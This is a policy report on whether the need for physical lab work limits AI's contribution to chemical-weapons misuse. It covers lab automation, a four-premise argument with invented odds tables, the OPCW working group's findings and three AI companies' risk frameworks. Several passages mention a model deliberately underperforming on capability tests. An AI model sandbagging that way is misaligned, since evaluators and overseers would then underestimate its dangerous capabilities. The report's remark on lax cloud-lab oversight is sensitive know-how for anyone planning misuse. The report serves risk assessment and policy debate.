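A lab can buy more furnaces and robots, but making them work together takes time. According to Berkeley Lab, work on the A-Lab began in 2020. Yan Zeng and a team of ten students and postdocs started building it in earnest in early 2022 and installed the last piece a little over a year later. Assuming all 11 worked on it full-time for a year, they could have used that time to process about 5,500 samples by hand, at two per person per working day. That is more than the A-Lab made in its first 18 months or so under AlabOS. Building a lab like this increases output only if the lab then stays busy for years.

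Cheaper equipment does not always save money. Canty and colleagues point out that less precise measurements may increase the number of experiments a project needs. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated problems. Full automation is not always worth the cost either. Fei and colleagues considered full automation technically feasible for their glovebox system, but had people seal the X-ray samples by hand, partly because of cost and robustness.

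Shared facilities, such as cloud laboratories, spread the expense, but users may have to queue for popular instruments, which adds waiting time to every cycle.

Automated laboratories also need regular maintenance. At the A-Lab, people load vials, crucibles and powders before each campaign, and roughly 4% of operations raise an error. In the glovebox version, most of the equipment stands along the walls, where people can reach it through the gloves. Each added machine increases throughput, but also adds to this work.

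Supply can limit which experiments a lab attempts. The A-Lab team had a list of 146 candidate materials that were expected to be stable in air, and chose 57 for which starting materials were readily available. Waiting for ingredients also reduces the benefit of automation. If every cycle in the chemist's project included a five-day wait for a delivery, the original cycle would take 15 days. With instant planning and one day of handling, it would take eight. The speedup would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold. She could avoid this by ordering ingredients for several cycles in advance, but only if she knew what the next experiments would need before seeing the results of the last one.

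## Whether physical work limits catastrophic misuse

Heat, furnace time and late deliveries slow down a chemist who wants a better battery. They would also slow down someone who wanted to hurt people, which is why some people worry less about AI and chemical weapons than about AI and hacking. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Mass harm with chemicals requires physical work.
2. Software-only AI cannot do that work.
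3. The available substitutes are scarce (skilled people), narrow (machines that someone owns) or supervised (remote services).
4. They will stay that way for the period in question.

Physical work limits the risk that AI adds. Safety researchers call this added risk "uplift", meaning the difference between what people can do with AI and without it. This conclusion does not extend to the total risk, since people made chemical weapons before computers existed.

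The argument uses "physical work" loosely, and its third premise combines strictly physical constraints with lack of skill and lack of permission. Skilled people are scarce because skill takes time to acquire, machines can do only a narrow range of tasks because their hardware is limited, and remote services are supervised because somebody has to give permission. Any one of these constraints could weaken without affecting the other two.

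### What a limit does to the odds

Take any demanding project that succeeds only if both the plan and the bench work are good enough. With invented figures:

| | Plan is good enough | Bench work is good enough | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| AI improves the plan | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Perfect plan | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| AI improves the plan and helps at the bench | 80% | 10% | 8% |

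Bench work caps the chance of success at 5%, however good the planning. Within that cap, AI still raises the chance fourfold, from 1% to 4%. Physical work can therefore be the bottleneck on a project even when AI greatly increases the risk. The cap itself rises if a model can tell from a photograph why an attempt failed, because the bench work is then more likely to succeed, as in the last row.

The chance that at least one person succeeds depends on both how many people try and each person's chance of success, so a low individual chance is reassuring only if few people try. If five people try independently, raising each person's chance from 1% to 4% raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 5% to 18%. If a hundred people try, the same change raises it from 63% to 98%.

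Nobody has good values for any of these quantities for real attacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data. The four premises can therefore support the claim that physical work makes success less likely, perhaps much less likely, but not that it rules success out.

### Harm without synthesis

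The first premise looks the safest, but somebody else may already have done the physical work, because industry makes and stores hazardous chemicals for ordinary purposes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the AI working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), mentions cyber threats to chemical facilities among the new security concerns, and an attack of that kind would not involve making anything.

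Defenders of the argument can reply that a chemical plant has staff, relief valves and hard-wired interlocks, so taking over its software does not give an attacker control of its chemicals. This is a fair point about plant safety, but it has nothing to do with how hard synthesis is. The four premises apply only to people who have to make a chemical themselves. AI companies generally assess cyberattacks separately from chemical weapons, with different tests and experts, so both assessments could miss an attack on a chemical plant unless somebody checks for it.

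### Software with no hands

The second premise is true by definition, but it is weak because a model stops being software-only as soon as a person carries out its instructions or a laboratory accepts its orders. Anyone who wanted to make something would arrange one or the other. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

A model with no equipment, no helper and no laboratory account still cannot make a milligram of anything, however intelligent it is. This matters when people interpret alarming results from computer studies. The OPCW's working group cites a study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. The output was a list of structures and predictions. The OPCW group reasonably treats the study as evidence that AI reduces the expertise needed to explore dangerous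 chemistry on a computer. That is a real concern, but a smaller one than if the study had shown that anybody could make the molecules.

An AI system that cannot do physical lab work may still reduce the amount needed, because correct instructions prevent wasted attempts like those at the DNA task in the 2025 biology trial.

### Scarce, narrow and supervised

Universities teach undergraduates to weigh, filter and purify, and synthetic chemistry is an ordinary profession, but few people have both the skill and the willingness to do harm. An ill-intentioned person who lacks the skill has to find a skilled accomplice, and everyone they approach might report them. An AI model would not remove this obstacle entirely, but it might replace some of the advice an accomplice would otherwise provide. The dispute over tacit knowledge is about how much of that advice a model can replace. Bench trials so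 far suggest a modest benefit, but the models they tested are now out of date.

There is a stronger case that machines can do only a narrow range of work. Automated platforms are reliable because their designers leave out difficult chemistry, and general-purpose robots still fail too often when handling ordinary glassware. Rapid improvement in robots would affect the fourth premise, but not the claim about what machines can do now.

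Supervision is the least certain of the three constraints, the others being manual skill and the limits of robots. Much of the checking at cloud laboratories appears to be voluntary, so someone planning misuse could choose the least careful operator. But supervision is also the only constraint that a government can deliberately strengthen, for example by requiring every operator to know its customers and review their orders. It therefore seems a mistake for policymakers to take supervision for granted, since policy largely determines whether it exists.

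### Novices, skilled groups and states

Whether the substitutes are really out of reach depends on who is looking for them.

| | Already has | Main limits | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time and an internet connection | Skill, equipment, permission | Information and diagnosis |
| Skilled group | Trained people and some money | Gaps in expertise, supplies, the risk of discovery | Knowledge from specialities the group lacks |
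| State | Laboratories, factories and staff | Treaties, deterrence, the risk of exposure | Faster research |

The argument that physical work limits catastrophic misuse is strongest for novices, who lack nearly everything a model cannot supply. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a small improvement in their chances of success may matter if many of them try.

For a skilled group, the physical work is difficult but familiar. The group can already run a reaction and recognise a failed one, but it may be held back by a question that none of its members can answer. If a model answers that question, the group has the practical skill to use the answer. Such a group could therefore gain more from a good model than a novice does, even though the model gives both the same answers.

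The third premise fails almost completely for states, because a state can hire chemists and build whatever laboratories it needs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that frontier models could accelerate such programmes. The physical stages would still limit how much time faster planning saves. But the main restraints on a state are its treaty obligations and its fear of the consequences, and physical work does little to reinforce either.

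Physical work probably limits the risk of catastrophic misuse by most individuals, but probably not by most governments. A claim that it limits the risk means little unless it specifies who poses that risk.

### How long the premises have to hold

The fourth premise refers to "the period in question", but people who make the argument seldom say how long that period is. Its length depends on what they want to use the argument for.

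When a company offers a model through its own servers, it can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. The premise that physical work limits catastrophic misuse then has to hold only long enough for the company to notice a change and respond. *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's policy, requires a review at least once a year, and Anthropic published five versions of its equivalent between February and July 2026. A company that watches laboratory automation closely could reasonably rely on physical limits for a year at a time.

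If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, however, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. The third premise would then have to stay true for as long as people can run the model, which could be decades. A developer that releases weights because robots are clumsy today is predicting that they will still be clumsy in the 2030s.

Recent progress is a reason to doubt such forecasts. In three years, AI agents went from programming a pipetting robot to programming robot arms that use instruments made for people. But equipment spreads far more slowly than software because someone has to buy it, install it and keep it running. A limit can also disappear for a well-funded laboratory long before it disappears for a person working alone. The premise seems reliable for novices over the next year or so, but much less reliable over the whole period that a set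 of public weights remains in use.

### What the OPCW's working group found

The OPCW's working group produced the fullest official assessment of these questions. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, worked through 2025, drawing on published research and 26 presentations. They reported in March 2026 and made 16 recommendations.

The group accepts that physical and practical barriers have mattered. It lists extensive tacit knowledge, which chemists gain by troubleshooting, improving and scaling up reactions, and access to starting materials, specialised equipment and supply chains. According to the group, AI tools can now lower the barriers to planning and save time by helping to find routes and choose reagents and conditions. These tools do not directly provide the equipment or materials the group lists.

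The OPCW group is more worried about automation. It expects automated laboratories, still most common in advanced research, to spread as the hardware becomes more modular and companies sell more of it. Operators can set them up so that people with little bench experience can use them remotely. In principle, the group says, a customer could combine AI planning with remote execution to have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any material or equipment.

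The qualifier "in principle" is important because the two main commercial cloud laboratories did not yet advertise such a service in mid-2026. The group is describing where the technology is heading, and it cites a review that finds the long-term path of self-driving laboratories hard to predict. It accepts the third of the four premises as a description of the past and doubts the fourth.

The group's most distinctive point is that automation could weaken the warning signs of misuse. Authorities have traditionally watched for unusual purchases of chemicals and equipment. If a remote laboratory does the work, the laboratory makes the purchases, and they may look entirely normal, so monitoring them gives authorities incomplete information. Less reliance on human expertise could weaken other familiar signs as well. This complicates the argument that physical work limits misuse, because physical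 work leaves traces as well as making success unlikely, and automation could remove some of those traces before it removes the difficulty.

Digital records from remote laboratories may replace purchase records, and the group expects access controls, identity checks and records of submitted jobs to become more important. It wants the OPCW to work with experts from member states on a list of signs of AI misuse, and to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses. How digital records compare with purchase records depends on whether operators keep them and somebody examines them.

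In its second recommendation, the group advises the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally, stay in contact with the universities and companies that develop them, and carry out regular technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. It asks for particular attention to reduced reliance on human expertise, remote execution and digital access. This is sensible, since the fourth premise is a forecast and someone should check it, but the recommendation does not itself establish a programme. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides about the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the assessment as purely scientific and technical and leave political considerations to the OPCW's Director-General and the member states.

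### How three AI companies treat chemical risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level calls for. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI said its framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

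| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential | Replaces rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon |
| OpenAI | "High": enables novices to create biological or chemical threats | "Critical": enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle of making a biological one when connected to equipment |
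| Google DeepMind | "Tracked": helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant harm | "Critical": helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The three frameworks treat physical execution differently. Anthropic's lower level covers making or obtaining a weapon and using it, so in theory a model that gave excellent advice to people who always failed in the laboratory would not meet it. Its higher level largely assumes that the team can do the physical work. The team in its example has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and lacks only a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

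OpenAI's "Critical" level is the only one of these that explicitly mentions equipment. It covers a model that, once connected to tools, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention, though the wording refers to biological threats, not chemical ones. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

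Google DeepMind uses expected harm, which is roughly the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Physical obstacles lower the probability, so they can keep a knowledgeable model below the critical level. The four-premise argument fits most naturally within this approach, but its result then depends on estimates that the company itself considers highly uncertain. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new tracked level but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

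OpenAI's threshold has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. That range covers almost every position in the debate about physical work. If bench work stops 99 novices in 100, the model could be far over the threshold or far under it, depending on how one reads the definition.

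Companies have not waited for proof that people could do the physical work before taking precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), treats the more capable Mythos 5 as having reached the company's lower chemical and biological level. Yet the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model in this way, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary.

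This seems the right way to handle the uncertainty. A company controls access to its model but not who owns a fume cupboard, so it makes sense for it to apply the protections it can without assuming that other barriers will hold. The company's own protections can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. Physical barriers are valuable partly because a mistake in a company's software does not remove them.

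For the higher level, Anthropic relies more on an argument about people. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 discusses the limiting factor in developing new weapons, and the company holds its judgement "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, says the question at this level is whether the model can replace expert researchers or significantly speed up their work. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments.

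Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Google's latest model separately for the tracked and critical levels. It also covers external testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

All three frameworks group chemistry with biology, and biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic's higher level concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which fits an infectious disease much better than a chemical, because a chemical can't reproduce and spread. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. According to MCNAIR, the newest automated test for the higher level, introduced in May 2026, involved designing RNA sequences.

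Organisms multiply by themselves, whereas making more of a chemical takes more material, equipment and time. Physical work should therefore limit chemical misuse more than biological misuse, but a single threshold covering both doesn't show how much more. A company could keep the same protections for both and still report the two assessments separately.

The companies also compare models against a different baseline than the four-premise argument does. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it also considers whether other public models are just as capable and less protected. If they are, a new release adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, the total risk can keep growing even though each release adds little. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's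 August 2026 assessment, praises the company for estimating both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist.

### What tests of knowledge can show

Most of the evidence behind these decisions comes from tests of what a model knows. In a typical test, the model answers expert-level questions or looks for mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and evaluators compare its answers with those of specialists.

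A low score can be informative because a model that makes basic errors about ordinary chemistry is unlikely to be a good adviser on difficult chemistry. This holds only if the testers got the model's best work, which they would not have if it deliberately underperformed. The result also may not apply to better models released later.

A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that missing information would no longer stop someone who asked the right questions and recognised the right answers, but not that a person would ask those questions, carry out the instructions properly or notice that a product was impure. In the biology trial, far fewer of the beginners with AI completed the core tasks than experts had predicted.

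However, a poor laboratory result with one model does not show that later models will be safe, because some of the difficulty that looks physical may come from missing information that a newer model can supply.

Tests with people and harmless materials give more direct evidence of whether physical work limits misuse, but they can't settle the question either. Researchers can't run a trial of the actual task, so they have to argue that success at a harmless task would carry over to it. Rare successes are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one novice in 1,000 would succeed, a trial would need about 3,000 participants and no successes, and the 2025 trial had only 153 participants.

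NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI worked with biology and security experts to map how someone might misuse its models, and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction. The company therefore monitors for patterns over time as well as single dangerous questions. If the same is true of chemistry, slow physical work gives the company more chances to notice misuse, because the person has to keep coming back for advice, and a knowledge test would not reveal this benefit.
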